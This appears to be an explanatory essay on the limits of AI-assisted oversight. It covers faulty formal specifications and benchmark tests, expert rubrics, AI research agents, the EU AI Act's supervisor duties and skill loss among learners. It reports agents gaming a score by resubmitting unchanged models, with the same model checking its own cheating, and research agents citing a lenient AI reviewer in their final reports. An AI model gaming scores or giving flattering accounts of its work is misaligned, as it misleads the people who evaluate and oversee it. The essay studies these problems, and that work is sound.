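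The researchers gave the tasks to three AI agents, which used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The agents could report that a fault in the task made a proof impossible, but had to support this with an argument or a counterexample. They identified faulty reference specifications in 80 of the 161 tasks. CLEVER's developers reviewed and accepted all of these findings. An earlier study that tested the specifications automatically had flagged only 18 tasks.

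This is one of the better results for AI-assisted oversight. People with the relevant skills had written the specifications, but about half were wrong, and AI agents found the faults. The set-up may have helped, because an agent that fails to prove two specifications equivalent can look for an input on which they disagree. A person can check that input much more easily than a general assurance that a translation is faithful.

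But in 13 other tasks, the AI's specification and the reference were both reasonable readings of the English description. For example, if a task asks for the longest word in a list and two words are equally long, the description doesn't specify which to return. To get around such mismatches, Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to write out up to four possible readings for each of 105 tasks. Only 15 of the 290 specifications it produced matched a reference, and these covered 11 tasks. A more capable AI might list the readings better, but only the person who wanted the program can say which one she meant.

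### Tests

Most software comes with tests, not proofs. A test runs the program on a particular input and compares the result with the expected one, so a test suite is a specification made of examples. The suite can be too loose or too strict. Suppose the bakery's tests assume a stock of 30 loaves and try orders of 10, 20 and 30. A program that never checks the stock would pass all three. If another test requires the exact message "Sold out", a correct program that prints "None left" would fail.

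OpenAI found many tests of the second kind when it audited SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real software problems that AI developers had long used to measure models' coding ability. In February 2026, it reported that of 138 problems that models often failed to solve, at least 82 (59.4%) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate for the whole collection may be much lower, because OpenAI chose the problems where flawed tests were most likely to show up. But even if all the other problems were sound, about 16% of the collection would be faulty. OpenAI also judged about 30% of 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a more difficult collection, to be broken.

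Some of the models' apparent mistakes were therefore mistakes in the tests. Such tests make benchmark scores wrong, but they could do more damage if used to reward models in training. A model would then be rewarded for guessing details that the tests required but were missing from the problem description. If the tests were too loose, it would also be rewarded for programs that passed without solving the problem.

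### Reading the statement instead of the proof

The strongest reply to all these examples is that somebody only has to check the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. This fits on one line, and most people who enjoyed mathematics at school could check a formal translation of it. Anthropic's recent formalization of the proof has 13 million lines, according to Bastounis and colleagues, so a proof checker spares people far more reading than any reviewer could.

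Garg's library builds on this idea. Each paper gets one compact file with its definitions and theorem statements, which a reviewer can compare with the paper without looking at the proofs. But Garg writes that errors are "most common" in the translation of statements, and that this check depends on contributors who know Lean well. They also need to know what the paper's terms mean in economics.

A short statement may also depend on definitions elsewhere in the code. If the code defines the smallest member of an empty set as 0, a reader who doesn't know this will misread every statement that uses the definition. CLEVER's reference specifications were also short, and half were wrong. In Kaufman's experiment, programmers recognised only about half of the incorrect assertions, although each concerned one short function. Checking statements takes much less time than checking proofs, but it requires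 much of the same knowledge.

AI could help people who don't read Lean by translating formal statements back into ordinary language. Bastounis and colleagues object that this second translation may also be unfaithful, so somebody has to check it too. Even an accurate translation may mislead. In English, the bakery's requirement would read "the number of loaves baked minus the number promised is at least zero", which would sound right to an owner who didn't know that "minus" has a different meaning in Lean.

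Concrete cases would probably help her more. An AI could ask whether the requirement should hold when she has baked 30 loaves and promised 40. She would say no, Lean would calculate that it does hold, and the fault would be obvious. She could answer without knowing Lean, because the question is about her own business. The method is less useful for the lemma in the Navier–Stokes proof, where only a specialist could say what the answer should be. It also depends on someone choosing a case that exposes the fault, which 40 loaves baked and 30 promised would not have done.

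The evidence on AI reviewers of formal statements is mixed. They did well on CLEVER and badly on Meta's textbooks, and the AI that wrote the statistics library could not find its own false statements. That AI was Claude Opus 4.5, which is older than the models in the CLEVER audit, so newer models may be better at this. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty. A fair test would plant known errors in the formal statements of research papers and compare AI reviewers with people who know the subject, people who know Lean, and people who know both.

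### What people can specify

Pure mathematics suits proof checkers because its theorems are fairly self-contained and Mathlib already defines many of the concepts. Applied mathematics is harder to formalize because, as Tekriwal and colleagues point out, the source may describe a procedure for calculating something rather than a theorem. Whoever formalizes it has to decide how to represent the problem and which assumptions to make about boundaries, rounding and approximation errors.

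The table shows how much a checker could settle in several kinds of work.

| Work | A checker can establish | Someone still has to judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A theorem in pure mathematics | The proof is valid | Whether the formal statement is right, and whether the result is new or important |
| A numerical simulation | The method's error stays within a stated limit | Whether the equations describe the real system |
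| A sorting program | The output is in order and has the same items | Very little, once the specification is right |
| A dosing calculator | The program applies its formula correctly to every patient | Whether the formula suits the patient |
| Advice on a contract | The dates and sums are correct | What the clauses mean together |

Software falls into several of these rows at once. A programmer can specify that a function only opens files inside one folder, but not that the code will be easy to maintain or that the product is worth having. A company might prove the first property and still need experienced developers to judge the other two.

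The hospital could have its dosing program verified in the same way. A Lean proof might show that the program applies the kidney formula correctly to every patient, including the frail 88-year-old, but she would still get too much gentamicin. Preventing this would require a specification that covers when the formula is unreliable, which a layperson may not know to ask for.

Proof checkers and tests can verify even less in contract law. A program can calculate how much the bakery owner owes for flour, but only after a lawyer has decided how the clauses fit together.

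## What experts are still needed for, and who will become one

AI developers who want to measure or train a model on specialist work have the same problem as the bakery owner, so they pay specialists to write down what a good answer contains.

### Writing the standard

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, tests models on thousands of medical conversations. For each conversation, medical specialists wrote a rubric, a list of criteria for judging the model's reply. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, every criterion has a point value, which may be negative, and a grader marks whether the reply meets it.

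A hypothetical rubric for a question about gentamicin awards 8 points for telling staff to measure the drug's level in the blood and 5 for adjusting the dose to a heavy patient's weight. It deducts 10 for recommending a dose without asking about the kidneys. A reply that asked about the kidneys and adjusted the dose correctly, but didn't mention measuring the drug's level, would score 5 out of 13. Either the hospital manager or an AI could apply this rubric.

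*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on office and professional tasks drawn from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy, and OpenAI has released 220 of them, along with an automated grading service. The best models were already approaching the professionals in quality, but the developers still needed experienced people to supply realistic tasks.

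There seem to be no public figures on whether developers are hiring more specialists or fewer. Automated grading reduces the need for experts to mark each answer. Researchers are also trying to get models to write the rubrics, judging by several 2026 papers cited in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026). But tests quickly become too easy for models, as GPQA did, and only a few people can write problems that are still hard for them. Developers may therefore need fewer experts for routine grading and more top experts to write new tests.

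Hiring people also doesn't guarantee human judgement. OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who read users' prompts and grade the answers. *AI’s human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026), an opinion piece, recounts a 404 Media report that OpenAI fired several of them for having AI do the work. A developer who trains on such grades relies on an AI's judgement while believing it is a person's.

### Two papers that the experts rejected

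Rubrics are of little use for open-ended research, where nobody knows in advance what a good answer looks like. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how far developers can control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a table of data has changed so much that a model's predictions may no longer be reliable.

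The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage and rented computing power for each question. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. They had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge the work in more detail than ordinary referees could.

The agents did all the engineering themselves, repairing crashing machines, running hundreds of experiments and producing complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a forecast had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. On the question about changing data, the agent tested a few signals from inside a model, found they didn't work, and concluded no such signal would. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". On the question about personas,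 the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

AI reviewers spotted many of these problems too. The agents could send drafts to another AI that saw only the finished paper, and it never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. Like the human reviewer, it criticised the hand-picked examples. A layperson who had read only these reviews would also have rejected both papers.

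The experts were better at recognising which faults mattered most. They considered the choice of data a fundamental flaw, while the AI reviews listed it among many minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats when they should have started again. One outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its recommendation in their final reports. A supervisor without domain expertise would have had to know which AI reviewer to ignore.

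Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the stricter AI reviewers recognise good research or just reject everything, because both papers were bad. Their own reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. Repeating one question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same failures, but two papers are a very small sample, and developers have released stronger models since.

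### What the mathematicians noticed

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published. Thirty specialists graded the systems' 39 proofs in June. At least two specialists read each proof, without knowing which system had written it.

For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a proof that needed no more than minor revisions. One of these proofs used a new approach that impressed the referees. The best single system scored six out of ten (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*).

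The referees repeatedly found that the AI systems worked out the routine steps in meticulous detail but hurried over the hardest ones. Some proofs relied on "standard arguments" for a crucial step, and some cited papers that did not contain the result. A lay reader would probably take the detail as a sign that the rest was sound too.

Missing steps may matter less now that AI systems can formalize many of their own proofs, because a proof checker would reject them. But a proof checker would not have caught that several solutions to one problem borrowed, without citation, from an earlier paper by the mathematician who had contributed the problem, sometimes line by line and down to the labels. A plagiarism program might have found the copied phrases, but a referee who knew the paper could also see that the AI had adapted the paper's argument.

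### Who set the measure for Anthropic's automated researchers

A study from August suggests that AI agents need much less expert help when someone can measure success in advance. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that make other AI models safer. The agents worked on ten problems, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and answering disguised harmful requests, and reduced all of them.

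For each problem, the researchers chose three to five tests. They measured improvement on each test as the share of "headroom" closed, where headroom is the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect score. Sandwiching uses a similar measure, but with the experts' score in place of a perfect one. If a perfect score is 1, a model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half its headroom. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which rewards methods that help on every test. If a method closes 50% of the headroom on one test and 8% on another, the ordinary average is 29% but the geometric mean is 20%. If the score on the second test doesn't improve at all, the geometric mean is zero.

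The researchers also rejected methods that clearly made a model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They hid one test for each problem from the agents, and the leading method beat the untrained model on all ten. The methods also worked on larger models and, with few exceptions, in longer conversations where another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour. But the agents did not eliminate the problems; in two comparisons on giving in to false beliefs, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the headroom.

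Twenty-eight human researchers proposed methods for seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The human researchers had up to eight hours each and could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts and so benefited from luck. But giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results, so they apparently did not need an expert's advice on what to try, at least for these problems.

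Before the agents started, people had used their expertise to decide which behaviours counted as failures, build and check the tests, and write the rules about cheating. Chen and colleagues propose that people keep choosing or building the tests while agents search for methods, which people then refine. The search costs about $4 an hour with an agent, compared with the $150 an hour the team paid human researchers, so it is the part of the researchers' work most likely to disappear.

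This division of labour doesn't help with a failure nobody has thought to test for, as Chen and colleagues also point out. Bowkis and colleagues consider this kind of ignorance more dangerous than an obvious lack of progress, because researchers might release an unsafe model believing they had fixed it. A high score on ten tests could contribute to that belief.

Reward hacking is another risk. The researchers identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a better score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported method. However, the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, powered the agents, approved their code and confirmed suspected cheating, so it could have failed to recognise some of the cheating.

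### Mistakes in the experts' answers

Experts also make mistakes when they write tests. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch said on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that it believed most of the flags were correct and would complete a thorough human review before releasing a corrected version.

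That version came out in June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. It corrected or removed 19 of the 50 hardest problems. If the recorded answers to all 147 had been wrong, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly would have scored only 58% on the original collection.

This is strong evidence that AI can help supervise experts. An AI-assisted review found many errors that the mathematicians who wrote and vetted the problems had missed, just as AI agents found faulty specifications in the CLEVER programming benchmark. But Epoch still needed people to decide whether each flagged error was real. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, so a layperson could hardly have made those decisions.

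Errors like these can distort any study that relies on experts' answers. First Proof reduced this risk by having a second mathematician referee each human solution before the test, which led some authors to revise their solutions.

### What EU law requires of supervisors

In some fields, the law will soon require competent supervisors. The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies that develop such a system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, override it and stop it.

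Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them in the job, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

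Neither article defines competence or requires a qualification in the field. The hospital manager could learn to read and override a dosing system's output, and to switch the system off, without learning that low creatinine can be misleading. A strict reading of "necessary competence" would probably exclude her, but a lenient one might not. The European Commission has to write guidelines on both articles, which could clarify this. For now, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies often treat an organisational chart as sufficient evidence of competent oversight, even though a chart doesn't show whether the person with authority over a system understands its mistakes.

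An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives two dates:

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
| --- | --- |
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If a private hospital installed a dosing system in 2027 and didn't significantly change its design, the rules might never apply to it.

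### Learning a skill with AI

Organisations will need competent supervisors, and many future supervisors are now learning their trades with AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several randomised trials of how AI affects learning. In one, about a thousand high-school students practised mathematics. Those who had an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided, equivalent to scoring about 50 instead of 60. A teacher who saw only the practice results would have overestimated how much the tutor helped students learn.

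The opposite happened in a trial where 968 people practised empathic communication. They did the talking while the AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved on most of the measured skills by 0.98 standard deviations, which is a large effect. Talking to someone in distress is very different from algebra, so the two trials aren't directly comparable, but it probably matters whether the AI does the exercise or comments on the learner's attempt. According to the review, this explanation is plausible but unproven, because the researchers controlled which tool people had but not how they thought.

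An experiment with logic puzzles gives some evidence that relying on AI help can weaken people's own skills. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved puzzles alone, then practised with simulated AI help available on request, then worked alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. People chose when to ask, so those who were struggling may have asked more, although the researchers measured everyone's ability at the start.

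Experienced programmers face the same choice. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. He compared their practice records with the entry lists of two international contests that ban AI and supervise their participants. People who used AI in addition to practising appear to have been more likely to qualify than those who used it instead of practising. The study was observational, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

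Yao also points out that two programmers can produce equally good work with AI even though only one of them has learned the skill. A company choosing its next code reviewer could not tell them apart from that work. It would have to watch them solve a problem without AI.

All these studies measured how well people did a task themselves, whereas a supervisor judges someone else's work. A small loss of skill in algebra might not matter for that. But Bainbridge thought that plant operators learned about a process by controlling it, and a trainee who has only ever approved doses an AI proposed would never have practiced choosing them.

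### Needing fewer experts can leave too few

AI could reduce the number of experts a field needs without making them unnecessary. Even then, the field might train too few, because trainees usually earn their pay by doing the routine work that AI takes over first.

Suppose the hospitals in a region need 100 expert pharmacists. Each works as an expert for 25 years, so four retire every year. Training takes five years in a junior post, and half the trainees go on to become experts. Forty junior posts then produce eight trained people a year, of whom four become experts and replace the four who retire. In general,

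experts the region can sustain = junior posts / 5 × ½ × 25.

Suppose AI halves the need for experts and does 90% of the routine work. If hospitals pay only for the juniors they need to do the other 10%, four junior posts remain.

| | Before AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts needed | 100 | 50 |
| Junior posts needed to replace them | 40 | 20 |
| Junior posts that routine work pays for | 40 | 4 |
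| Experts those posts can sustain | 100 | 10 |

The region needs half as many experts as before but can sustain only a tenth as many. If retirements are spread evenly, it still has more experts than it needs for about 14 years, because it starts with 100 and has a net loss of only 3.6 a year. During that time, no hospital has a financial reason to train more. Once the shortage appears, new trainees take five years to qualify.

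Better teaching would help, but even if AI tutors cut the training from five years to two, the same four posts could sustain only 25 experts, half the number the region needs. The region would also have to fund more junior posts than the remaining routine work justifies, and any hospital that did so would risk losing its newly qualified pharmacists to one that hadn't paid for their training.

These figures are invented, and a field in which AI mostly takes over senior work would develop differently. A fall in junior hiring would not prove that this process had begun, since employers also hire fewer juniors in a recession. The number of people who complete their training would be better evidence, but it would only show the change years later.

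AI safety research could have the same problem. If agents can search for training methods at $4 an hour, employers have less reason to pay junior researchers to do it. But Chen and colleagues leave the design of tests to people, and many researchers probably learn to design good ones by trying methods and seeing why they fail.

A hospital that wanted to keep training pharmacists could have juniors calculate some doses before seeing the AI's answer, then check both against the patient's measured blood levels. It would be paying them for work the AI could do in seconds. But a junior who had calculated a gentamicin dose for a frail 88-year-old, and then seen how much of the drug was still in her blood the next day, would be more likely to question the next low creatinine result.
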